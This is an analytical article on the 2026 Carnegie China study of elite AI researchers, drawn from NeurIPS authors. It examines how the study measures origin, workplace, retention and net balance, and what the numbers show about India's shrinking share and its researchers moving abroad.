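# India as an exporter of elite AI researchers in the 2026 Carnegie China study

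## How the Carnegie China study counts top AI researchers

The Carnegie China study counts the people who write leading AI research papers and sorts them by the country where they took their first degree and the country where they now work. In the 2026 edition, China passed the United States as the country where the largest number of them work. India's place is disputed. The Hindustan Times, in its data column "Number Theory", read the results as a contest between China and the United States, with India as a "preparatory school" for researchers who work elsewhere. How well the numbers support that reading depends on who is counted and which group each percentage is based on.

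### The project and the conference

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, published *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, on 23 September 2026. Carnegie China is the endowment's East Asian centre. It is based in Singapore and Ma is its director, according to *The Most Important People in the U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), the National Committee on United States-China Relations' page for a talk Ma gave to the committee.

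MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's think tank in Chicago, launched the series in June 2020 as the Global AI Talent Tracker (MacroPolo, 2020), and a second edition followed in 2023. Ma was then MacroPolo's managing director, and WRAL TechWire's *In One Key Artificial Intelligence Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S.* quotes Ma under that title. MacroPolo closed in 2025, and Carnegie China took over the series with version 3.0.

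Every edition draws all its researchers from the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a yearly meeting where machine learning researchers present new work. According to MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019, or 21.6% of submissions, and 2,671 in 2022, or 25.6%. In 2025 it accepted 5,823. The Economist put submissions that year at more than 21,000, so the acceptance rate was again roughly a quarter.

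This series counts anyone with an accepted NeurIPS paper as a "top AI researcher". MacroPolo described the group as the top 20% or so of AI research talent, and Ma and Yang call its members the "Navy Seals" of the field. The 20% looks like the acceptance rate for papers, which is different from a percentage of researchers. A scientist at a company that publishes little never enters the ranking. A student who is fifth author on one accepted paper counts as much as the professor who led the work. The group has also grown fast, as the number of accepted papers quadrupled between 2019 and 2025. A country that only doubled its number of NeurIPS authors over those years would therefore almost certainly have lost share.

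Ma and Yang use only NeurIPS mainly because the earlier editions did, which allows comparison over six years. The drawback is that one conference represents a whole field. MacroPolo acknowledged this limitation in *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019), a forerunner of the Tracker based on papers from NeurIPS 2018, and recommended citation counts, other conferences and machine learning contests as further measures.

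### From 25,677 authors to 10,280

The 5,823 papers of 2025 had 25,677 authors, of whom Ma and Yang traced 10,280, or 40%. Carnegie Endowment gives the number traced as "more than 10,000". The exact figure comes from an article Ma wrote for The Washington Post in November 2026, which the Chinese news portal Ifeng summarised in *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026).

Earlier samples were much smaller. For the 2019 forerunner, MacroPolo researched 69 randomly chosen authors with Chinese surnames and reported a margin of error of 7.8 points either way. The first Tracker covered 675 researchers, according to *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025). Matt Sheehan also co-authored that Tracker.

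OpenReview, the website NeurIPS uses to handle submissions, made the jump possible. Authors enter their own education and jobs in their profiles there. According to *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026), Ma and Yang used authors with a full career history, from first degree to current employer. AI coding tools helped them process the data, and people checked the results.

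The 2025 sample is bigger and was also selected differently. It includes only authors with complete profiles, so an author who lists no first degree is left out, whereas a random draw gives every author the same chance of being included. A bigger sample reduces random error, but it doesn't correct the bias that arises if, say, doctoral students in Beijing fill in their profiles more carefully than senior scientists in California.

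The one outside check comes from The Economist, which applied MacroPolo's older method to a random 600 papers from NeurIPS 2025, with almost 4,000 authors. It found that 51% of them had taken their first degree in China, compared with Ma and Yang's 57%. Chance is unlikely to explain the six-point gap, because even if each paper's authors all came from the same country, the margin of error for 600 papers should be only four or five points. If The Economist's figure is right for all authors, about 47% of the 15,400 or so whom Ma and Yang did not trace would have to have taken their first degree in China, ten points below the share among those they did trace. That is plausible, since their sample favors people with complete profiles. The gap may also reflect a difference in counting, since sampling papers instead of people gives authors with several accepted papers a better chance of inclusion.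 Either way, it seems reasonable to allow for an error of a few points in the large shares.

### One researcher through the coding

Meera, a hypothetical researcher, has a bachelor's degree from an Indian Institute of Technology, a PhD from the University of Illinois and a job at a software company in Seattle. NeurIPS accepted a paper with her name on it in 2025, so she is one of the 25,677. She is also among the 10,280 because her OpenReview profile lists both degrees and her job.

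If a researcher earned her bachelor's degree in India and works in the United States, the study lists India as her origin and the United States as her workplace. The charts show her PhD as a stage between the two, but it affects neither label.

The study defines a researcher's country of origin as the country of their undergraduate degree, not their nationality or birthplace. Someone who grew up in Pune and went to college in Michigan counts as American in origin, while someone who went to college in India still counts as Indian after becoming a US citizen. Sheehan and Zhuang call the undergraduate degree a "rough proxy" for country of origin, which is why MacroPolo, in the 2019 forerunner, used a researcher's high school where it could find one. The proxy works best for countries whose strongest students mostly go abroad after the bachelor's degree, because those who leave for college are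 counted under the country where they study.

The workplace label is also imprecise. In the earlier datasets, it covered study as well as employment, so doctoral students counted toward the country where their university was. In 2019, MacroPolo classified employees of multinational companies by the company's headquarters, so a researcher at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing counted as working for an American institution. Ma and Yang write that they followed the methodology of previous editions. If that includes the headquarters rule, an Indian researcher who moved home to work at a Google or Microsoft laboratory in Bengaluru would still count as working in the United States, and India's figures would understate how many researchers live there.

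### Four measures

Four quantities come out of this coding, and they are easy to confuse. Let N be the number of traced researchers, 10,280 in 2025. For a given country, let O be the number whose origin is that country, W the number who work there, and S the number who did both, that is, who took their first degree there and work there now. Then:

- origin share = O / N
- workplace share = W / N
- retention rate = S / O
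- net balance = W − O

The origin share and workplace share are percentages of the whole sample. The retention rate is a percentage of only the country's own graduates, so a country can have a high retention rate and a very small workplace share, or the reverse. Meera, who graduated in India and works in the United States, adds one to India's origin count (O) and one to the American workplace count (W). She raises India's origin share, lowers its retention rate, and shifts the net balance down by one for India and up by one for the United States.

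Net balance also equals (W − S) − (O − S), which is the number of people who work in the country with a first degree from elsewhere, minus the number of its own graduates who work elsewhere. Since W and O are both shares multiplied by N, net balance is also N × (workplace share − origin share), which can be used to check the published numbers.

### Results for the United States and China

The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives the workplace shares to one decimal place. The other published figures are from the Carnegie Endowment, and the last row is calculated using the formula above.

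| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace share, 2022 | 46.4% | 27.1% |
| Workplace share, 2025 | 34.2% | 40.6% |
| Origin share, 2025 | 13% | 57% |
| Retention rate, 2025 | 89% | 69% |
| Net balance, 2025, as published | +2,145 | −1,729 |
| Net balance, 2025, from the formula | about +2,180 | about −1,690 |

For the United States the calculation is (34.2% − 13%) × 10,280, and for China it is (40.6% − 57%) × 10,280. Both results are within about 45 researchers of the published balance. Rounding can account for the difference, since origin shares of 13.3% and 57.4% would reproduce the published numbers almost exactly.

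Carnegie Endowment presents the net balances under the heading "brain gain vs. brain drain", as each country's net gain or loss "in 2025". Each balance is the number of researchers who work in a country minus the number who took a first degree there, so someone who emigrated in 1995 counts the same as someone who emigrated last spring. The United States' balance of 2,145 is therefore not the number of researchers who moved there in 2025. The balances also cover only the 40% of authors whom the study traced, so they are not headcounts for NeurIPS or the AI workforce. The same limits apply to the study's ratio of "talent flows", which is 30 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States for every American-origin researcher in China, down from 46 in 2022.

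The retention rates make it possible to estimate how many researchers each country keeps, loses and gains. Of the roughly 1,370 researchers in the sample who took their first degree in the United States, about 1,220 still work there and 150 work abroad. Another 2,300 or so work in the United States with a first degree from elsewhere, bringing the total working there to about 3,520. Of the roughly 5,900 researchers who took their first degree in China, about 4,070 work there and 1,830 work abroad. Only about 100 people in the sample work in China with a first degree from another country. China therefore leads as a workplace almost entirely because it keeps its own graduates, while the United States relies mainly on graduates from other countries.

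Because each researcher has one origin and one workplace, the net balances of all countries add up to zero. The American gain exceeds the Chinese loss by 416, so the rest of the world, including India, has a combined net loss of 416 researchers. Some of these countries have net gains, and others have much lower balances.

China's retention rate rose from 57% in 2022 to 69%. Ma and Yang think the likely causes are a booming job market at home and tighter American visa rules, particularly for Chinese graduate students in science and engineering. South Korea keeps 77% of its researchers, second only to the United States, and Europe keeps 60%. China's net balance is still very negative because its origin share also rose, by 11 points from 46%. In points of share, which allow a fair comparison between samples of such different sizes, China's deficit shrank from about 19 in 2022 to about 17 in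 2025.

Comparisons with 2022 need some care because sources differ on that year's figures. Sheehan and Zhuang, citing the second Tracker, put 42% of that year's researchers at American institutions and 28% at Chinese ones, while the 2026 study gives 46.4% and 27.1%. The American share therefore fell over three years by 12 points using the 2026 study's baseline, or 8 using the older one. China gained about 13 points on either baseline. The discrepancy is far too small to change the finding that China overtook the United States, but a difference of four points in the baseline makes small changes since 2022 hard to measure reliably.

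The size of the older sample also makes the figures for countries with small shares less certain. If the 2022 edition covered about as many people as the 675 in 2019, a country with a share of 5% to 10% had a margin of error of roughly two points either way in 2022, which is as large as the two-point fall that Ma and Yang report for India.

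## India's share of researchers by place of undergraduate study

About 4% of the researchers in the 2025 sample took their first degree in India, down from 6.2% in 2022 and 8% in 2019. The text of the Carnegie Endowment study gives only the size of the latest drop, 2 percentage points. The 2022 and 2025 figures come from a report by the South Korean news agency Yonhap, which the US edition of Herald Economy ran as *최상위 AI 인재들, 미국보다 중국 많이 선택…한국 4위* (2026). The 2019 figure is from the first Global AI Talent Tracker, as China Banking News reported it.

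| Place of first degree | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 29% | 46.3% | 57.4% |
| United States | 20% | 19.8% | 13.3% |
| Europe | 18% | 7.2% | 6.4% |
| South Korea | – | 4.8% | 5.7% |
| India | 8% | 6.2% | 4% |

India produced more of these researchers than South Korea did in 2022, but South Korea, which has less than 4% of India's population, had overtaken it by 2025.

ThePrint, an Indian news site, gave a higher figure for 2019, reporting that 12% of "elite" AI researchers had studied in India, more than in any other country except the United States. That percentage covers a smaller, more selective tier within the Tracker, so comparing it with the 4% for 2025 would make India's decline look much steeper than it was.

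The 2019 column is less reliable than the other two. Europe's share falls from 18% to 7.2% in three years, an implausibly large drop, and the editions may have grouped European countries differently. India's 2019 figure doesn't have that problem, but it comes from an older dataset and a much smaller sample.

### Why a smaller share can mean more people

If a country's share of authors falls from 5% to 3% while the total doubles from 10,000 to 20,000, its number of authors rises from 500 to 600. The number rises whenever the total grows by a larger factor than the old share divided by the new one, which here is 5/3, or about 1.67.

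India's share fell from 6.2% to 4%, so the total number of NeurIPS authors had to grow by a factor of 1.55 (6.2/4) for the number with an Indian first degree to stay the same. The conference had 25,677 authors in 2025, but MacroPolo gives only the number of papers for 2022, so this estimate uses the growth in papers instead. Papers rose from 2,671 in 2022 to 5,823 in 2025, a factor of 2.18. If the number of authors per paper stayed about the same, the number of authors with an Indian first degree grew by a factor of roughly 1.4 (2.18/1.55).

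India's 4% share of the 25,677 authors in 2025 is about 1,030 people. At the 2025 ratio of 4.4 authors per paper, the 2022 conference would have had about 11,800 authors, and India's 6.2% share would have been about 730. Both estimates are rough because they depend on the sampled researchers resembling those left out. It is still fairly safe to conclude that India's count rose. For it to have stayed flat, the 2022 conference would have needed about 16,600 authors, or 6.2 per paper. The 2019 sample, which Sheehan and Zhuang describe as 675 authors from 175 randomly chosen papers, had 3.9 per paper.

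The samples contain about 195 Indian-educated researchers for 2022 and 411 for 2025. These counts don't measure growth, because Ma and Yang traced many more people for 2025.

India is very probably sending more people to NeurIPS than it did in 2022, but its numbers are growing more slowly than its competitors'. By the same method, the number of authors with a Chinese first degree grew by a factor of 2.7, South Korea's by 2.6, Europe's by 1.9 and the United States' by 1.5. India's grew by a factor of 1.4 in three years, so its share fell by a third.

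### How much of the fall comes from China's rise

An 11-point gain for China lowers the combined share of all other countries by 11 points, however many researchers they produce. Ifeng, summarising Ma's article in The Washington Post, points to the scale of Chinese education, reporting that China awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering in 2020, compared with 500,000 in the United States.

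Leaving China out of the sample helps separate this effect from India's own performance. All other countries together made up 53.7% of the sample in 2022 and 42.6% in 2025. India's share of that group was 6.2/53.7, or 11.5%, in 2022. Had that share stayed the same, India would have made up 11.5% × 42.6%, or 4.9%, of the whole sample in 2025.

China's rise therefore accounts arithmetically for the fall from 6.2% to 4.9%, which is 1.3 of the 2.2 points India lost, or a little under 60%. India lost the other 0.9 points to countries other than China.

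Between 2019 and 2022, by contrast, China's rise can explain all of India's fall. Researchers who did their undergraduate study outside China made up 71% of the 2019 sample, and India's 8% of the full sample was 11.3% of that group, almost the same as the 11.5% in 2022. MacroPolo noted at the time that India and Canada had seen "relative declines" as places of origin, and India's was relative to China.

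Among researchers who did their undergraduate study outside China, India's share fell to 9.4% between 2022 and 2025. The United States' share fell from 37% to 31%, a slightly smaller proportional decline than India's. South Korea's share rose the most, from 9% to 13%, while Europe's rose from 13% to 15%.

Some of the drop in India's share could also reflect how the study defines origin. If more of India's strongest students now leave the country before their bachelor's degree, India's share would fall even if the same number of Indians write papers. The study's categories can't show whether this has happened.

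### Is the fall larger than sampling error?

For a simple random sample of n people, a share p has a 95% margin of error of about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

The 2022 sample turns out to have been considerably larger than the 675 people of 2019. Yonhap's report in Herald Economy mentions that 1,460 people in the 2022 sample had studied in China. Since they made up 46.3% of it, the whole sample must have been about 3,150. The margins for India are then:

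| | India's share | Sample | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 8% | 675 | ±2.0 points |
| 2022 | 6.2% | about 3,150 | ±0.8 points |
| 2025 | 4% | 10,280 | ±0.4 points |

India's share fell by 2.2 points from 2022 to 2025, well outside the margin of error of about 0.9 points for that change. The earlier fall of 1.8 points, from 2019 to 2022, is within its margin of 2.2 points, so chance alone could have produced it. The margin for each change is the square root of the sum of the two years' squared margins.

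These margins are too narrow because they treat every author as an independent draw. The 2019 edition sampled papers and included all their authors. Co-authors often work in the same laboratory and may well have studied in the same country, so the fourth author of a paper from Beijing adds little information once the first three are known. In the extreme case where each paper's authors all share a country of origin, the 675 people in the 2019 sample amount to 175 independent observations, and the margin on India's 8% doubles to 4 points.

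If the 2022 edition drew its authors the same way, the margin of error on the change from 2022 to 2025 is roughly 1.7 points in the extreme case, which is still smaller than the observed fall. Real papers are more mixed, so the true margin should be between 0.9 and 1.7 points, and India's decline since 2022 looks real.

The evidence that India lost share to countries other than China is weaker. Among researchers who did their undergraduate study outside China, India's share fell from 11.5% to 9.4%, a drop of 2.2 points when calculated before rounding. The margin of error on that change is about 1.8 points even if the researchers were sampled independently, and moderate clustering among co-authors would make it larger than the drop. India more likely than not lost ground to the rest of the world as well as to China, but the data can't confirm it.

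These margins don't account for the change in how Ma and Yang selected people. The Economist's random draw of papers put China's share at 51% instead of 57%. If 51% is right, and India keeps the same proportion of the non-Chinese share, India's share in 2025 would be 4.6%. The fall since 2022 would then be 1.6 points, which still exceeds the margin for independent draws but not the margin for the extreme case of clustering.

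The 2026 study's figures for 2022 may rest on a different or larger dataset than the one MacroPolo used in *Regional Dives*, its regional breakdown of the 2022 data. MacroPolo warned that its sample contained fewer than 35 top researchers for the Middle East. That would be about 1% of a sample of 3,150, yet Iran and Israel alone had about 6% in 2019. MacroPolo did report a relative decline for the region, but the size of the gap suggests that the datasets may differ. That would fit with the four-point difference between the two publications in the share of researchers working in the United States in 2022.

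### No Indian institution in the top 30

Ma and Yang also rank the 30 leading institutions, and no Indian institution appears in the list for either 2022 or 2025. The ranking appears to go by where researchers work rather than where they studied, although Carnegie Endowment describes it as one of institutions "producing top AI talent". Stan calls it a ranking of workplaces, and Herald Economy specifies that it goes by the affiliation of the papers' authors. Google, which doesn't award degrees, came first in 2022.

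The list gives an Indian Institute of Technology no credit for a graduate who now works at Stanford, so India could educate far more NeurIPS authors than it does and still not appear on it.

Doctoral students probably have a large effect on which institutions rank in the top ten. MacroPolo's earlier datasets counted them at the university where they were studying, and nine of the top ten institutions in 2025 are universities. A country that trains few PhD students in machine learning will struggle to place an institution in the top ten, however good its undergraduate teaching.

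The ranking also favours countries whose researchers are concentrated in a few large institutions. MacroPolo used a fractional count of authors, which typically divides the credit for each paper among its authors, and Ma and Yang say they kept to the earlier methodology. Each institution is then ranked on its own total, so a country with a dozen medium-sized groups could miss the top 30 while a country with one large group gets in. This could affect India, because the Indian Institutes of Technology are separate institutions.

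An institution that is not on the list can still have research at the conference. The International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad, for example, has research going to this year's meeting, according to India Education Diary's *IIIT-H's Research That's Headed To NeurIPS 2026* (2026).

The Economist's ranking is the closest thing to a ranking of institutions by first degree. Ifeng reports that in it, nine of the ten universities that educated the most NeurIPS 2025 authors are Chinese. Tsinghua alone accounts for 4% of authors, and MIT, the leading American university, for 1%. The samples differ, but by these figures India's colleges together educate about as many NeurIPS authors as Tsinghua does.

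KAIST, South Korea's leading science and technology university, rose from 15th place in 2022 to third in 2025, behind Peking University and Tsinghua and ahead of MIT, Stanford and Google. MacroPolo had already named KAIST in the 2022 data as a main driver in training and keeping what it called an entirely domestic pool of talent. South Korea's share of first degrees also rose over those three years, so KAIST grew as more Koreans entered the field.

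Singapore seems to have taken another route, relying mostly on researchers and doctoral students from abroad. The National University of Singapore rose from 25th to 13th and Nanyang Technological University from 29th to 16th, and by 2025, 271 people in the sample worked in Singapore. Yet MacroPolo found in the 2022 data that the country had one of the worst retention rates in the Asia-Pacific region, and it educated so few top researchers that MacroPolo's regional chart put it under "Others", along with Mongolia and Sri Lanka. India, by contrast, has a sizeable number of graduates in the field but no institution large enough to make the list.

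## Where researchers who studied in India go next

Most top AI researchers who earned their first degree in India work abroad, usually in the United States. In 2019, about four in five of them were at American institutions and almost none were in India. By 2022, about one in five worked in India. The Carnegie Endowment study's written findings include no retention rate or net balance for India in 2025. Other published figures suggest that the retention rate was below 60% and that India had a net loss of at least 140 researchers in the sample, probably closer to 300.

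### Graduate school and the move abroad

About 411 people in the 2025 sample earned their first degree in India. The written findings don't include how many of them went abroad for graduate school, and the written findings of earlier editions don't include this figure either.

Where Indian graduates do their PhD probably has a large influence on where they work. A chart in MacroPolo's second edition shows that the vast majority of non-American researchers who complete a PhD in the United States stay there. If Indians follow the same pattern, those who go to the United States for a doctorate will usually stay to work. Jagran's *AI टैलेंट की जंग* (2026), a Hindi newspaper report on the contest for AI scientists, gives the example of Anima Anandkumar, who studied at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras and went on to work with Caltech and Nvidia in California.

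The best figures on where researchers who studied in India now work are from 2019. Sheehan and Zhuang report that 59% of that year's 675 researchers were at US institutions, and that 11% of those, or about 44 people, had taken their first degree in India. Across the full group, 8%, or about 54 people, had taken their first degree in India, so roughly 81% of them were in the United States. Because the published percentages are rounded, the true figure could be anywhere from 72% to 91%. Of the researchers who had studied in China, 56% were at US institutions and 37% at Chinese ones.

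Some of those 44 were probably still doctoral students, since the early datasets counted students at their universities. That leaves about ten Indian-origin researchers outside the United States. Hardly any of them can have been in India, because MacroPolo found that nearly all Indian researchers had gone abroad.

Indian news coverage at the time made the loss sound even more complete. ThePrint's *12 per cent of elite AI researchers come from India* reported that a negligible percentage of the most elite researchers worked in India, and IndiaAI, the Indian government's AI portal, reported that none did. Both were describing the "top 0.5%" of researchers. If the 0.5% refers to submitted papers, it covers about 33 of the 6,614 submissions. At 3.9 authors per paper, that is about 130 people, of whom about 15 had studied in India. Even if India typically retained 10% or 15% of such researchers,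 it would be unsurprising to find none of those 15 working there.

### The rise in retention by 2022

MacroPolo's second edition found that one-fifth of Indian-origin researchers had stayed to work in India in 2022. It called India "a significant exporter" but noted that the country's ability to keep researchers was growing.

The increase is probably real, but its size is uncertain. If three of the 54 Indian-origin researchers in 2019 worked in India, about the most consistent with "nearly all" being abroad, retention rose from 6% to 20%. If the 20% figure describes the roughly 195 Indian-origin researchers in the 2022 sample, chance is unlikely to explain the increase. If MacroPolo used a smaller sample, with perhaps 40 Indians, the increase is only just outside the margin of error. Co-authors from a single Indian laboratory could also have moved the figure by several points.

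Some of the one-fifth may also have been doctoral students in India who could still leave. If so, part of the rise would come from more of them getting papers into NeurIPS before deciding where to work.

The rise in India's retention rate was part of a general trend. MacroPolo found that 42% of all top researchers worked outside their country of origin in 2022, down 13 percentage points from 2019. China's retention rate rose from 37% to 57% over the same period. India's rate started much lower, and in 2022 it was still about a third of China's.

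### Retention and net balance in 2025

India does not appear in either of two 2025 rankings in Herald Economy. One lists the places where the most researchers work, down to Singapore with 271. The other ranks places by the share of graduates they keep, down to Europe at 60.1%. If the study ranks India as a separate country, at most 271 people in the sample work there, and India keeps at most 60.1% of its graduates.

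The study counts 411 researchers of Indian origin and at most 271 working in India, so India's net balance is −140 or lower. The table compares this with the balances of the other large sources. The balances for the United States and China are as published, while those for South Korea, Europe and India are calculated from origin and workplace figures.

| First degree in | Researchers | Retention rate | Net balance | Net balance per 100 graduates |
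|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,369 | 89% | +2,145 | +157 |
| South Korea | 586 | 77% | −99 | −17 |
| China | 5,903 | 69% | −1,729 | −29 |
| Europe | 658 | 60% | +48 | +7 |
| India | 411 | below 60% | −140 or lower | −34 or lower |

Even on the assumption most favourable to India, it loses more researchers than South Korea does, although it educates fewer. It also loses a larger share of them than China does. China loses far more in total only because it educates 14 times as many of these researchers as India.

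Retention alone does not determine a country's or region's net balance. Europe keeps a smaller proportion of its graduates than China or South Korea, yet its balance is slightly positive because about 310 people with first degrees from elsewhere work there. (Herald Economy lists the United Kingdom separately as a workplace, so this calculation assumes that the European origin figure also excludes it.) South Korea has only about 35 such arrivals, and its balance depends almost entirely on keeping its own graduates. A country that keeps few of its graduates needs arrivals on Europe's scale to break even, and there is no sign that India has them.

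The true figures for India are very likely worse than these limits. To match Europe's retention rate of 60%, India would have to have tripled its own rate in three years, with about 247 of the 411 working in India. China's rate rose by 12 points over the same period. If India's rate stayed at 20%, about 82 of its graduates work in India and 329 abroad. If it rose as much as China's, to 32%, 132 work in India and 279 abroad. Allowing for up to 35 arrivals, as in South Korea, India's net balance would be roughly between −245 and −330.

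Either way, India has more researchers abroad than Europe, which has about 263, although Europe educates 60% more researchers. Among the five largest sources, only China would have more abroad.

These estimates could overstate the loss if the 2026 study kept MacroPolo's rule of assigning researchers to the country where their employer is headquartered. Indians at American companies' laboratories in Bengaluru would then count as "abroad". This could matter more for India than for South Korea, since just 40 such people would change India's retention rate by ten points.

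### What fell in the United States

Ma and Yang write that "the share of Indian talent working in the United States fell as well." The sentence has two possible meanings. A smaller proportion of Indian-origin researchers may now work in the United States, or Indians may make up a smaller proportion of the researchers who work there. The two measures can move in opposite directions, as this invented example shows:

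| | Starting year | Later year, case A | Later year, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian-origin researchers | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Of these, working in the US | 60 | 100 | 70 |
| Proportion of Indians who work in the US | 60% | 50% | 70% |
| All researchers working in the US | 600 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Indian proportion of the US workforce | 10% | 12.5% | 7% |

Indian researchers can make up a growing share of the American workforce even as a smaller proportion of them choose the United States, if their total number rises enough. Their share of that workforce can also shrink while a larger proportion choose the United States, if researchers from elsewhere arrive even faster.

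China is an example of Case A. According to Herald Economy, the proportion of Chinese-origin researchers who work in the United States fell from 31.8% in 2022 to 21.2% in 2025. Multiplying these percentages by the number of Chinese-origin researchers in each sample gives about 464 people working in the United States in 2022 and 1,251 in 2025. Their share of all sampled researchers working there rose from 31.7% to 35.6%, which matches the increase of 4 percentage points that Ma and Yang report.

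The Chinese case also helps clarify the wording about India. *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026), a report on the study by the Indian news agency IANS, cites Ma as noting that the share of Chinese-origin researchers working in the United States had increased. The phrase is nearly the same as the one about India, and for China it can only refer to the share of the American workforce, since the other measure fell by more than ten points. MacroPolo's second edition, whose methods the 2026 study follows, also had a chart of where researchers at US institutions come from. Ma and Yang therefore most likely mean that Indians make up a smaller part of the American workforce.

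This is true under either meaning. The Indian share of the US workforce equals India's origin share, multiplied by the proportion of Indians who work in the United States, divided by the US workplace share. Between 2022 and 2025, India's origin share fell by more than a third, while the US workplace share fell by about a quarter. So if the proportion of Indians working in the United States had stayed at, say, 70%, their share of the US workforce would have fallen from 9.4% to 8.2%. If that proportion fell, their share fell further.

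A fall in the Indian share of the American workforce is weak evidence that Indian researchers are turning away from the United States, because it could come entirely from India's smaller share of researchers by origin. In the same example, the proportion of Indians working in the United States could have risen from 70% to almost 80% without restoring their share of the American workforce.

Indian-origin researchers probably made up 6% to 9% of the elite AI workforce in the United States in 2025, compared with 11% in 2019. This is a rough estimate. If all 411 of them worked in the United States, their share would be 11.7%, and if only the 329 who work abroad were all there, it would be 9.4%. If about two-thirds of those 329 were there, as is the case for Chinese researchers who work abroad, it would be a little over 6%.

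### The claim that 2% stay and 80% go to the United States

According to a claim in circulation, only 2% of top AI researchers trained in India stay there and 80% go to the United States. The claim has appeared alongside a figure of 38% for China's share of researchers, which suggests that it came from a website that presents its material as MacroPolo's. The site's own *The Global AI Talent Tracker* is labeled "Version 3.0", the number Carnegie China uses for its 2026 edition. It is also labeled as using data from 2025 conferences, but its findings describe 4,622 researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024.

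The site's figures for China give good reason to distrust it. *China's AI Talent Base Is Growing* (2024), an article on the same site, puts China's retention rate at 11% in 2024, down from 16% in 2019. Sheehan and Zhuang, working from the original dataset, put the 2019 rate at 37%. Ma and Yang report 57% for 2022 and 69% for 2025. If all these figures were right, China would have lost most of its top researchers after 2022 and won them back within a year of 2024. The article also gives 72% as both the share of all China-educated researchers who work in the United States and the share of those leaving China who go there. These shares can't be equal if 11% stay in China.

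The claim about India is nevertheless close to what the genuine 2019 data show. About 81% of Indian-origin researchers were then in the United States, and one person staying out of 54 would be a retention rate of about 2%. Whoever first published the numbers may have taken them from the first edition or come close to them by chance. The claim was out of date by 2022, when MacroPolo found a retention rate ten times as high, and nothing in Ma and Yang's findings suggests that India has since fallen back to 2%.

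### Return moves and permanent stays

A retention rate doesn't reflect what happened between the first degree and the present job. If Meera, the hypothetical researcher in Seattle, moved back to Hyderabad and published at NeurIPS again, she would count as retained, just like a classmate who never left. India's one-fifth in 2022 could therefore include people who came home after a PhD abroad. If Meera instead returned to run a company and stopped publishing, she would drop out of the sample, and India's figures would show no gain.

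The data could reveal more than the retention rate does, because the study also records where researchers went to graduate school. A researcher who went from an Indian college to an American doctorate and back would show up as a distinct path, but one who worked abroad for ten years between an Indian doctorate and an Indian professorship would not. Other statistics show that skilled Indians do return. In its *Top Talent Tracker, Q2 2026* (2026), for instance, BCG interprets arrivals in India from the United States, the United Kingdom, the United Arab Emirates and Canada as mostly Indians coming home, but the tracker covers highly skilled workers of every kind.

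The study may also not yet show the effects of recent American visa restrictions and cuts to research funding, according to experts cited by IANS, because many of the researchers in the sample chose to study or work in the United States years earlier. An Indian who published in 2025 as a fifth-year doctoral student there probably applied in 2019 or 2020.

Learning whether emigrants stay for good requires following the same people over time, as Sheehan and Zhuang did for China in December 2025. They looked up where the 100 Chinese-origin researchers at US institutions in the 2019 sample worked six years later. Eighty-seven were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were at institutions in other countries.

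Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers. The ten who returned to China included two startup founders, two leaders at large technology companies, and five professors. One of the founders was Yang Zhilin, whose company Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models, so even a few returning researchers can matter a good deal to their home country.

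The follow-up also suggests that researchers returning from America account for only a small part of the rise in China's retention rate, from 37% in 2019 to 69% in 2025. In 2019, 56% of Chinese-origin researchers were at US institutions. If a tenth of them went home, the retention rate would rise by only about six points, to 43%. Most of the increase must have come from newer researchers who stayed in China. Sheehan and Zhuang, who warn that the data are limited, similarly conclude that the United States has kept the Chinese researchers it already had but seems to attract a smaller proportion of new ones.

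India's rise by 2022 may have the same explanation, but the published figures can't show whether it does. Sheehan and Zhuang followed only researchers of Chinese origin, and no comparable follow-up of Indians appears to exist. One would be feasible, since the same dataset includes about 44 Indian-origin researchers at US institutions. With so few people, though, a finding that 87% were still in the United States would have a margin of error of about ten points. That would be precise enough to show whether most of them stayed, but not whether Indians go home more or less often than Chinese researchers.

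## The Hindustan Times analysis and other Indian commentary

The Hindustan Times concluded from the Carnegie China study, in its September 2026 "Number Theory" column, that the contest for AI talent is a two-horse race between the United States and China, and that India is a "preparatory school" for researchers who work elsewhere. The first conclusion is accurate for where the researchers in the study work, although the two countries were just as dominant in 2022. The second fits the evidence on where India's graduates end up, but it suggests that India supplies more researchers than it does.

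### A two-horse race

The combined workplace share of the United States and China, based on the figures in The Information, was 73.5% in 2022 and 74.8% in 2025. The table adds the 2019 figures. China's 2019 workplace share is an estimate, calculated by multiplying its 29% origin share by its 37% retention rate.

| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work in the United States | 59% | 46.4% | 34.2% |
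| Work in China | about 11% | 27.1% | 40.6% |
| Work in either country | about 70% | 73.5% | 74.8% |
| First degree from either country | 49% | 66.1% | 70.7% |

The 1.3-point rise in the joint share of the United States and China since 2022 is within the margin of error, which is about 1.8 points even if the researchers were independent draws. The joint share rose by almost 5 points from the older 2022 baseline of 42% in the United States and 28% in China. On either baseline, at least seven in ten of these researchers already worked in the two countries in 2022.

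The balance between the United States and China changed much more. In 2019 the United States had more than five times as many of these researchers as China. Its lead had fallen to 19 points by 2022, and by 2025 China led by 6. "Two-horse race" therefore describes 2025 better than 2019 or 2022.

China needed both a larger share of graduates and a higher retention rate to overtake the United States. If it had still kept only 57% of its graduates in 2025, about 3,470 people in the sample would have worked there, slightly fewer than the roughly 3,520 in the United States. If its retention rate had risen to 69% but its share of graduates had stayed at 46.3%, about 33% of the sample would have worked in China, again just below the American share. The American figure would probably have been higher in both cases, since some of the missing Chinese graduates, or the people who replaced them in the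 sample, would have worked in the United States.

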